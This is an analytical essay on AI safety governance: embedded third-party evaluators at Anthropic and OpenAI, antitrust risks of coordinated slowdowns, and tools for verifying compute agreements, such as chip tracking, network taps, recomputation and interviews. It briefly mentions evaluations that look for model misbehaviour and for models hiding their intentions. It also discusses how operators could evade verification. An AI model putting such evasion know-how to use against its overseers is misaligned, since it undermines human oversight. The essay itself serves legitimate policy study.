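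Six days later, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that no standards for such work exist yet.

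Anthropic's other main evaluator, the nonprofit METR, raises its own money and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. In August, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That makes independent funding seem feasible, though Anthropic's planned spending alone averages $200 million a year.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and it creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So in practice each company picks its own auditor. None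 of the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) specifies who should pay.

Gan points out that the accord also sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In his example, even if every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also governed their pace.

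State law could make outside checks compulsory. Anthropic has supported several state transparency bills, including SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how Amodei went further in June, calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models. But compulsion alone wouldn't make auditors independent, because a law could still let each developer hire and pay its own.

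### What has happened since September

The first dispute was over who controls what evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions.

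By 15 October, Anthropic had given a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval before it publishes.

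OpenAI's preparations were more troubled. In the autumn it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A CNBC article, reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), covers both accounts. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An evaluator who depends on employees to point out problems will find fewer problems if those employees are afraid to talk.

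On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

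Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no existing standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

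These evaluators could find serious safety failures, but they don't yet do the job Fudenberg and Koh have in mind. Each works under an agreement with one company to study that company's models, and none is required to tell a rival that the company has sped up. The labs have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to compare the labs.

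### When the audited company is the customer

More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for independence on 18 September. An evaluator should not belong to or be governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture has difficulty meeting the second condition because it and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

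Separate funding isn't enough either. Gyges argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and too close to it socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. A joint fund could replace the company's money and make access a contractual right, but it would have to recruit from the same small community.

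The best evidence on how much an auditor's dependence on its client matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many polluting plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own private auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative for two years and published the results in 2013.

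Researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a reformed system, where auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

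Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, and the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

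If every violation the old auditors reported was real, they reported only about one in eight of the actual violations. An AI evaluator that behaved the same way would provide at most a 12% chance of detection, even if it discovered every secret advance. That is well below the 32% in Gan's example, and also below the 17% that would suffice with a court penalty. Better equipment couldn't make up the difference, because the evaluator would still fail to report most of what it found.

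The result also shows a gap in the researchers' letter. A plant in Gujarat could pressure its auditor without offering a bonus for a clean report, because it could hire a different auditor the next year. A ban on paying auditors according to their findings leaves that pressure in place. Appointing the auditor for several years, with no way for the company to end the appointment, would reduce it, as would having someone else choose the auditor.

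A joint fund could copy most of the Gujarat design. Each company would pay a fixed amount before any inspection, under one of the cost-sharing rules available to states, and no company could reduce its payment after a bad report. The fund would then choose the evaluators, pay them the same whatever they found, and have a second team repeat part of their work. The Gujarat experiment tested its reforms together, so a fund that adopted central payment without the repeat checks might not get the same improvement.

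Some of the design would be harder to transfer. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors for random assignment to be effective. If only three or four organisations can evaluate a frontier lab, the lab can guess who is coming and try to stay on good terms with all of them. Moving evaluators between rivals also gives each lab more reason to fear leaks. AI evaluations are also harder to check than chimney readings, which a second engineer can repeat, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer, which would at least give a second team a definite claim to test again.

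The companies also shouldn't control the pool alone. Each would like strict checks on its rivals and lenient ones on itself, and the easiest compromise is lenient checks for everyone. If Gujarat's factory owners had run a central pool, they might well have chosen the same obliging auditors. The fund's board therefore needs a majority of outsiders, and preferably a regulator who receives the findings when the companies do.

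### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

A joint fund for checking only safety practices would raise fairly ordinary legal questions. The legal risk becomes serious when competitors agree to develop more slowly and pay a monitor to make sure they all do. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements between companies that limit or control technical development, if they restrict competition and affect trade between member states. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

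Regulators have applied the European rule to companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. An AI slowdown would aim to make the product safer, but it too would be an agreement between rivals to do less than they could.

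The monitor could be liable as well. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, worked for producers of heat stabilisers, a type of plastics additive, while they fixed prices and divided up markets and customers. It organised and attended their meetings, collected and shared their sales figures, and offered to mediate when they disagreed. The Commission fined it €348,000. AC-Treuhand argued that the ban didn't apply to it because it sold no heat stabilisers and was only a paid adviser. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice rejected this argument, ruling that a company that knowingly and actively helps a cartel can break the law even if it does no business in the cartel's market.

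A joint AI monitor would do some of what AC-Treuhand did. It would collect confidential figures from competitors, tell them whether the others were keeping to a common limit, and help settle disputes. But AC-Treuhand's clients were secretly raising prices and had no lawful purpose to offer in their defence. A monitor's legal position would depend mostly on whether the agreement it served was lawful. If it wasn't, the monitor's good intentions might not protect it, and under European law the agreement would be void. The companies would then lose their main advantage over states, which is that they can enforce their promises in court.

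On economic grounds, companies should learn of a rival's progress quickly, because this makes pacing easier to sustain. But competition authorities worry about exactly this kind of exchange. A monitor could reduce the risk by keeping the figures confidential and reporting only whether each company is within the limit. This would keep rivals from seeing each other's plans, costs and release dates, though it wouldn't make an unlawful limit lawful.

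American law already offers some help for joint research. Gan notes that the Justice Department's guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies a *rule of reason* to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, which means a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. The act provides a milder test but does not exempt these projects from antitrust law. It fits a shared project to build monitoring tools much better than a promise to train fewer models. Even the regular standards meetings that the White House accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

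European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Companies could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits every consumer. But they would have to judge for themselves whether that argument works, and a regulator could disagree years later.

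Informal encouragement from a government gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the US Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The President's signature on a voluntary accord would probably not protect a pacing agreement between the signatories either.

The safest course is for a legislature or regulator to set the limit itself. Each company would then be obeying the law without needing an agreement with its competitors, and the government could charge them all a levy to pay for the monitor. The companies would also no longer choose the evaluator. A legislature could instead exempt a specific agreement from antitrust law if officials supervise it. The United States did something similar in 2020, when an agreement under the Defense Production Act gave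 companies a defence against antitrust claims for coordinating supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

Such an exemption would have to be narrow. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits, and a limit that keeps newcomers behind the leaders would have that effect. The exemption could cover only the limit and its monitoring, forbid discussion of prices or customers, let smaller companies join on equal terms, and expire unless the legislature renews it. It would bind only the country that granted it. American labs sell their models in Europe, so even if Congress exempted them, they would be exposed to Article 101 until European authorities accepted the arrangement.

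## Choosing what to check and with which tools

A promise such as "we have paused" is too broad for any monitor to check, because research on stronger models could mean a training run lasting months, a few small experiments, or AI agents searching for better algorithms. The parties have to replace the promise with narrower claims that evidence could prove false.

### From a promise to claims

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives three examples of claims to check: that a set of chips is only serving users, not training anything; that the model it serves is one that has passed certain tests; and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The verifier can check these claims only if it knows the chips exist, so it first has to count and locate them.

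| Claim | What would make it false | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| We have declared all our large clusters | Missing chips or an undeclared site | Declarations, inspections, chip tracking, satellite and energy data |
| This cluster only serves users | Training on the same chips | Power patterns, network taps, limits on data links |
| It runs the approved model | Another model in memory | Proof of memory erasure, recomputation, reports from chips |
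| This training run follows agreed code and data | Different code or data, or extra work alongside | Recomputation, network taps, an account of all chip time |

Interviews and whistleblowers can help with all four.

The parties also have to agree on how much computing a project must use before the rules apply to it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. That ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computing. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly so that verifiers can leave smaller users alone.

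Compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove anybody is safer. A verifier could confirm that a training run stayed under the compute ceiling even if better algorithms had made the resulting model dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Counting the chips

The count begins with each party declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and their owners. Inspectors then count the chips on site and install tamper-evident cameras to detect whether declared chips leave the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspections like these could start immediately if governments granted access.

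New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A verifier could record each AI chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that worked, hidden chips would mainly be a problem at the start of an agreement, because the parties could not add new ones.

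The existing stock of chips is much less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A verifier could also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

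Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false answers, so Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need chips with better security than today's.

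### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images and energy records can help analysts find undeclared data centres. Analysts look in the images for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. They can then check whether the site draws a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do and most commercial buildings don't. Satellite imaging doesn't require permission from the country being observed, but getting energy records usually requires an electricity company's help.

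In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that these methods can still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. In the satellite study behind this estimate, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment at smaller sites looks much like that of a hospital or office building.

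Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a country could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found. They add that intelligence agencies may do better and that the effect of deliberate concealment is especially uncertain.

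Whether 10,000 chips is a worrying number depends on the compute limit. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a hidden site achieved 40% of that rate, 10,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, and even 1,000 chips would exceed it in a month. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit that low.

Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at 10^27 operations. By the same arithmetic, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that limit, but one with 100,000 chips would need nine or ten months, which is still within the 12-month response window in Gan's example. A higher limit makes hidden sites less of a problem, but it also permits much stronger models, and better algorithms would make those models stronger every year.

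Energy data have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts may come from an ordinary data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. He considers power monitoring usable now for coarse detection, but identifying AI specifically would take more engineering and other signals.

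### Serving users or training

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is being used for. *Workload classification* uses software trained to distinguish kinds of work by their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

At that accuracy, a verifier who classified 1,000 jobs would misclassify about 50. The verifier could use the method to select jobs for a closer look, but not to settle an accusation. The 95% figure applies only to cloud providers that cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who wants to mislead it, and its accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

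A physical limit may be more reliable than a classifier. Training a model across many groups of chips normally requires the groups to exchange large updates, while serving users mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside.

Sending text to 10,000 users at 50 tokens (short pieces of words) a second each, with four bytes per token, requires a link of 2 megabytes a second. A single update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than a day to send over that link. Training normally takes thousands of updates.

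Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with small changes to existing technology, and the verifier would never need to see the code. But the limit would stop the cluster from doing permitted work that needs fast links. It would become less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, and it wouldn't prevent a group from training a model small enough to fit on its own chips.

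*Network taps* give more detail. A tap is a device on a data cable that copies some of the traffic so that analysts can compare it with what the declared work should have produced. Traffic between servers is on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap can keep only a random sample. Traffic between chips is roughly ten times faster, and tapping it would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

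A tap can reveal that a cluster is exchanging data in a way its declaration doesn't explain, but it can't read encrypted traffic without the key. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to prove from tapped data that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. As of late 2026, taps between servers are at the pilot stage, and both sides would also need reason to trust them.

Even if inspectors could tell perfectly whether a cluster was serving a model or training one, a pause could still have a gap. A lab could use an approved model to run thousands of AI agents that look for better algorithms. The cluster would only be serving, but its output would be research on stronger models. Parties who want to stop this also need rules about who may use the model and for what. Compliance with those rules is harder to check from outside a machine than the movement of data.

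### Which model is running

A verifier can check the model by first confirming that the machine's memory is empty, then watching the operator load the approved model, and later testing a sample of the answers.

In the first step, the verifier sends the machine enough random data to nearly fill its memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it from its own memory must have overwritten what was there before. If the memory holds 1,000 gigabytes and the random data take up 980, at most 20 gigabytes remain for anything else. That could hold a model with about 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, which is far smaller than a leading model.

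This *proof of erasure* applies only to that machine at that moment. It can't show what the machine did earlier or that no copy of the old model exists on another machine. The verifier also needs to know that the machine isn't storing the random data elsewhere. Amodo names proof of erasure as a supporting tool and lists memory wipes among its current projects. Baker and colleagues describe such a test only as something network taps "may be able" to do, so it belongs with the tools that still need trials.

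After the approved model is loaded, the operator records the requests it receives and the answers it gives. The verifier picks some requests at random, runs them through its own copy of the approved model on a secured machine, and compares the answers. Small differences between chips can change an answer even when the operator is honest, but Baker and colleagues think that operators can control this cheaply when a model is serving users. A larger difficulty is that the records may contain customers' private data, so the comparison must happen where neither government can read the records.

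The chips could also report their own use. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate stating which model, code and data the chip used. *Confidential Computing*, a related feature, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

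Reports from chips could be the most precise evidence, because other tools have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. They are also the hardest to trust when the prover owns the chip and the prover's own industry may have designed it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips are secure enough, and mention that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Ansari classes chips that count their own operations as an idea without a working prototype.

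### Rechecking a training run

*Recomputation* tests whether a training run happened as declared. While training a model, the developer regularly saves snapshots of it, along with the code, data and settings that led from each snapshot to the next. Once these records can no longer be changed, the verifier picks some snapshots at random, loads each one into a secured cluster, repeats the training that followed it, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

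Suppose a violation touches 100 recorded segments, and the verifier rechecks each segment with a probability of 2%. The chance that it rechecks none of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of detection is about 87%. Gan's example needs only a 32% chance of detection, which requires rechecking each segment with a probability of about 0.4%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger violations.

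| Segments the violation touches | Detection if the verifier rechecks 2% | Recheck rate needed for 32% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.04% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting long forbidden runs but poor at detecting short ones.Aiming for a higher sampling rate also costs more. If repeating a segment takes as much computing as the original, rechecking 2% of the work of 100,000 chips takes 2,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, these cost $60 million. Rechecking 0.4% takes 400 chips, which cost $12 million. Neither figure includes the building, electricity or guards.

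The example assumes that the verifier recognises every bad segment it repeats. If it recognises only half of them, a 2% rate gives a 63% chance of detection instead of 87%, and a 32% chance requires a rate of nearly 0.8% instead of 0.4%.

Honest segments can also fail the comparison. Suppose the developer records 10,000 segments a year, and one honest recheck in 1,000 produces a mismatch. If the verifier rechecks 2% of segments, it makes 200 rechecks and has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If it rechecks 0.4%, it makes 40 rechecks, and the chance is 4%. In Gan's example, no agreement survives once the chance that a false alarm ends the pause exceeds about 16%. The verifier should at least recheck a mismatched segment again before reporting it to anyone.

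Recomputation can show that the declared work produces the declared result, but a match doesn't prove that the developer did that work. Baker and colleagues separate this check from the question of whether the developer could have produced a matching record some other way. To answer that question, the verifier needs extra conditions, such as a starting point and an order of training data that the developer didn't choose. The verifier can also test whether the model has memorized its most recent training data best, as models normally do.

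Researchers have done only limited testing of these conditions. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, so the failures that team publishes may be more useful evidence than Amodo's pilot.

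These percentages apply only to recorded work. An undeclared data centre adds no segments to the records, so the verifier has no chance of choosing one of that centre's segments, even if it repeats every declared run in full. A high recheck rate therefore can't make up for a weak search for hidden sites.

### Accounting for all the chip time

Work can also be missing from the records of a declared data centre. To find it, the verifier compares the time its chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses the formula

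chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The verifier assumes the highest value a skilled developer could reach, because assuming a lower value would let an efficient developer hide extra work.

A cluster of 10,000 chips running for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. If the developer declares 1.08 × 10^25 operations, they would account for 6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.2 million would be enough for about 2.2 × 10^24 undeclared operations, more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling for a banned run. But an honest developer would leave the same gap if its software reached only 42% utilisation.

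Power meters help narrow the gap by showing when the chips were running. A detailed record of power use over time may also show whether the work resembled the declared run. Power use doesn't give a direct count of operations, because the energy each operation needs depends on the type of work and on the chip's speed and temperature. Ordinary meters already exist. Metering each chip would give smaller errors than metering each server rack, but it could require making and installing millions of devices.

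Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could help an inefficient developer reach the assumed utilisation. This would shrink the false gap and save the developer money, but also give technology to a rival. They expect such methods to be most useful early in an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing is less dangerous.

### What employees know

People can notice violations that machines don't detect, such as the construction of an undeclared site. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many people who build and maintain the data centres. A government could tell fewer people about a secret project, but it would still need engineers, suppliers and technicians.

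Under the programme Baker and colleagues outline, the prover regularly sends employees to a building the verifier controls. Each employee talks to the verifier in private and checks the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. An employee who doesn't know of any violation may still notice that a number is wrong. Because many employees go, a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informant. Both sides agree on the questions beforehand so that the interviews don't become a way to collect trade secrets.

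Suppose 300 people know of a secret advance and each independently has about a 0.13% chance of revealing it in time. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is then 32%. If only 20 people know, each needs about a 1.9% chance of revealing it to give the same overall chance. Independence is a generous assumption, because a government would choose the 20 for their loyalty and could watch all of them.

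Rewards and legal protection could raise these chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. But the former OpenAI employee described colleagues as afraid to speak to outsiders, and a government can put far more pressure on its citizens than a company can on its staff. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are ready to use in late 2026, but nobody knows how often they would expose a state project. They may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know what a lab is doing.

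### How the main proposals combine the tools

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment, one with network taps and the other with power meters and recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a different scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They would install simple devices in data centres that only do verification, and build a data centre, checked by both sides, where programs could test sensitive records without revealing them. They think this could make rules on data centres verifiable "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort.

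Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty covers even that work. They judge that, under these conditions, states couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then.

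The other two proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The 2024 catalogue by Scher and Thiergart matches tools to three aims: locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and making sure that tests examine the right model. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the tools into one system, in which the parties would move existing chips into monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each facility is training models or serving them. The treaty would also restrict research towards superintelligence, and the parties would check compliance with this mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

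| Proposal | Available first | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, six layers | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Chip features, network taps, power meters with recomputation |
| Harack and colleagues, devices and a shared data centre | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on data centre computing, within about five years |
| Scher and Thiergart, catalogue | Inspections and chip counts | One type of add-on device in under two years, most other tools in years |
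| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Chip location and monitoring, in stages | New checks as algorithms and training methods change |

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries put it into effect now, which seems to contradict the Oxford estimate of several years. Much of the difference comes from how much access each proposal expects. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues want a system that also protects military and commercial secrets, which would take longer to build. Two governments in a hurry could therefore start verification sooner by accepting more intrusive inspections. If they refuse such inspections, they have to start the research early.

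As a fallback, the draft treaty also has the operator switch off any chips whose use the verifier can't establish, and the verifier confirms that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this option when they judge that a state could control the chips it has declared. Confirming that chips are off is far easier than checking a cluster in use, but those chips can't serve customers or run safety research, so weak verification tools lead to lost income and research.

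Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these four, and found that they focus mostly on chips already being monitored. The proposals offer less help with stopping countries from acquiring chips outside the system or with finding hidden ones. Progress on detection may be harder, however, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that research should concentrate on it.

The timelines are rough and depend on funding. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type of add-on security device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That period has passed, and Amodo's pilot covers a single rack, but the field has had little funding. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024 and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware tools announced in 2025.

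Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. If the work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, shortly before the pause that Plan A schedules for 2035. A company could shorten the wait by replacing old chips early, but Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

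These figures suggest an order in which to spend, though they don't give the price per finding needed for Gan's formulas. A joint fund could pay for larger recomputation trials before the parties grant access, and for inspectors, chip counts and interviews as soon as they do. It could do less about undeclared sites, because the intelligence agencies that have the best tools for finding them won't want to share those tools. Chip tracking is the main exception, and every month without it adds to the number of chips that a future verifier would have to find.

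## Building equipment that both sides can trust

Inspections, network taps and recomputation all require a government to let its rival's people or devices near its most valuable technology. A country that intends to comply may still refuse, because the evidence that would show its compliance could also help the rival win a race or a war.

### When openness is dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this conflict between openness and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

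Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of inspections out of their model because they think it is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They also show that if access carried no security risk, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could keep granting more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Equipment that proved compliance and revealed nothing else could therefore do more to make an agreement possible than a bigger inspection budget would.

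Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, although by 1996 it had suspended its banned programmes, which it planned to restart once sanctions ended. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide. An AI verifier could make the same mistake if it treated every refusal as proof of a violation.

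A state may also want to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks and made France doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany. A country whose AI programme is further behind than its rival believes would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

Gan's example can be used to estimate roughly how much exposure an agreement could survive, though Gan doesn't make this calculation. Suppose inspections teach one country enough to raise its share of strategic control in a later race from 50% to 60%. A race is then worth 1.24 to it instead of 1.0, so getting caught hurts it less, and deterring it takes a 36% chance of detection instead of 32%. The worst effect is on the other country, whose payoff from a race falls to 0.76. If the shift reaches about 17 percentage points, that payoff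 falls to 0.6, the same as its payoff from waiting. Beyond that point, the other country would no longer restart its programme after catching the first country cheating, so no monitor could deter the first country.

### The secrets in a data centre

The most obvious secret is a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The code, data and algorithms behind the model are also valuable, because a rival could use them to build something better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors could also learn about a data centre's hardware, the weaknesses in that hardware and the security systems around it. A thief or saboteur could use this information.

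Because these secrets differ greatly in size, they need different protection. A hidden channel sending one kilobyte a second would take more than six years to leak a 200-gigabyte model, but only a few seconds to leak a two-page description of a new training method. Limiting how much a monitoring device can transmit therefore protects weights fairly well but does little to protect algorithms. To protect algorithms, the prover also has to control what the device sends. Neither measure protects the layout of the guard posts, which an inspector can remember.

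AI meets most of the conditions that Coe and Vaynman think make inspections dangerous. Permitted and forbidden work look alike, and both may run in the same building as the country's best models. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites that belong to civilian firms and play no part in national security. Many data centres still fit that description, though fewer will if armies and intelligence agencies move more of their work onto the same chips.

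### Information barriers

An *information barrier* is a device or procedure that gives the verifier an agreed answer and withholds the data behind it. American negotiators used this idea in talks on the INF treaty, which covered intermediate-range missiles. They had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union refused, and Washington eventually decided it couldn't accept them either. It then proposed monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles made there. The Americans knew this would let the Soviets hide some violations. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans accepted this limit because the arrangement still made cheating visible enough, at a much lower risk to their own secrets.

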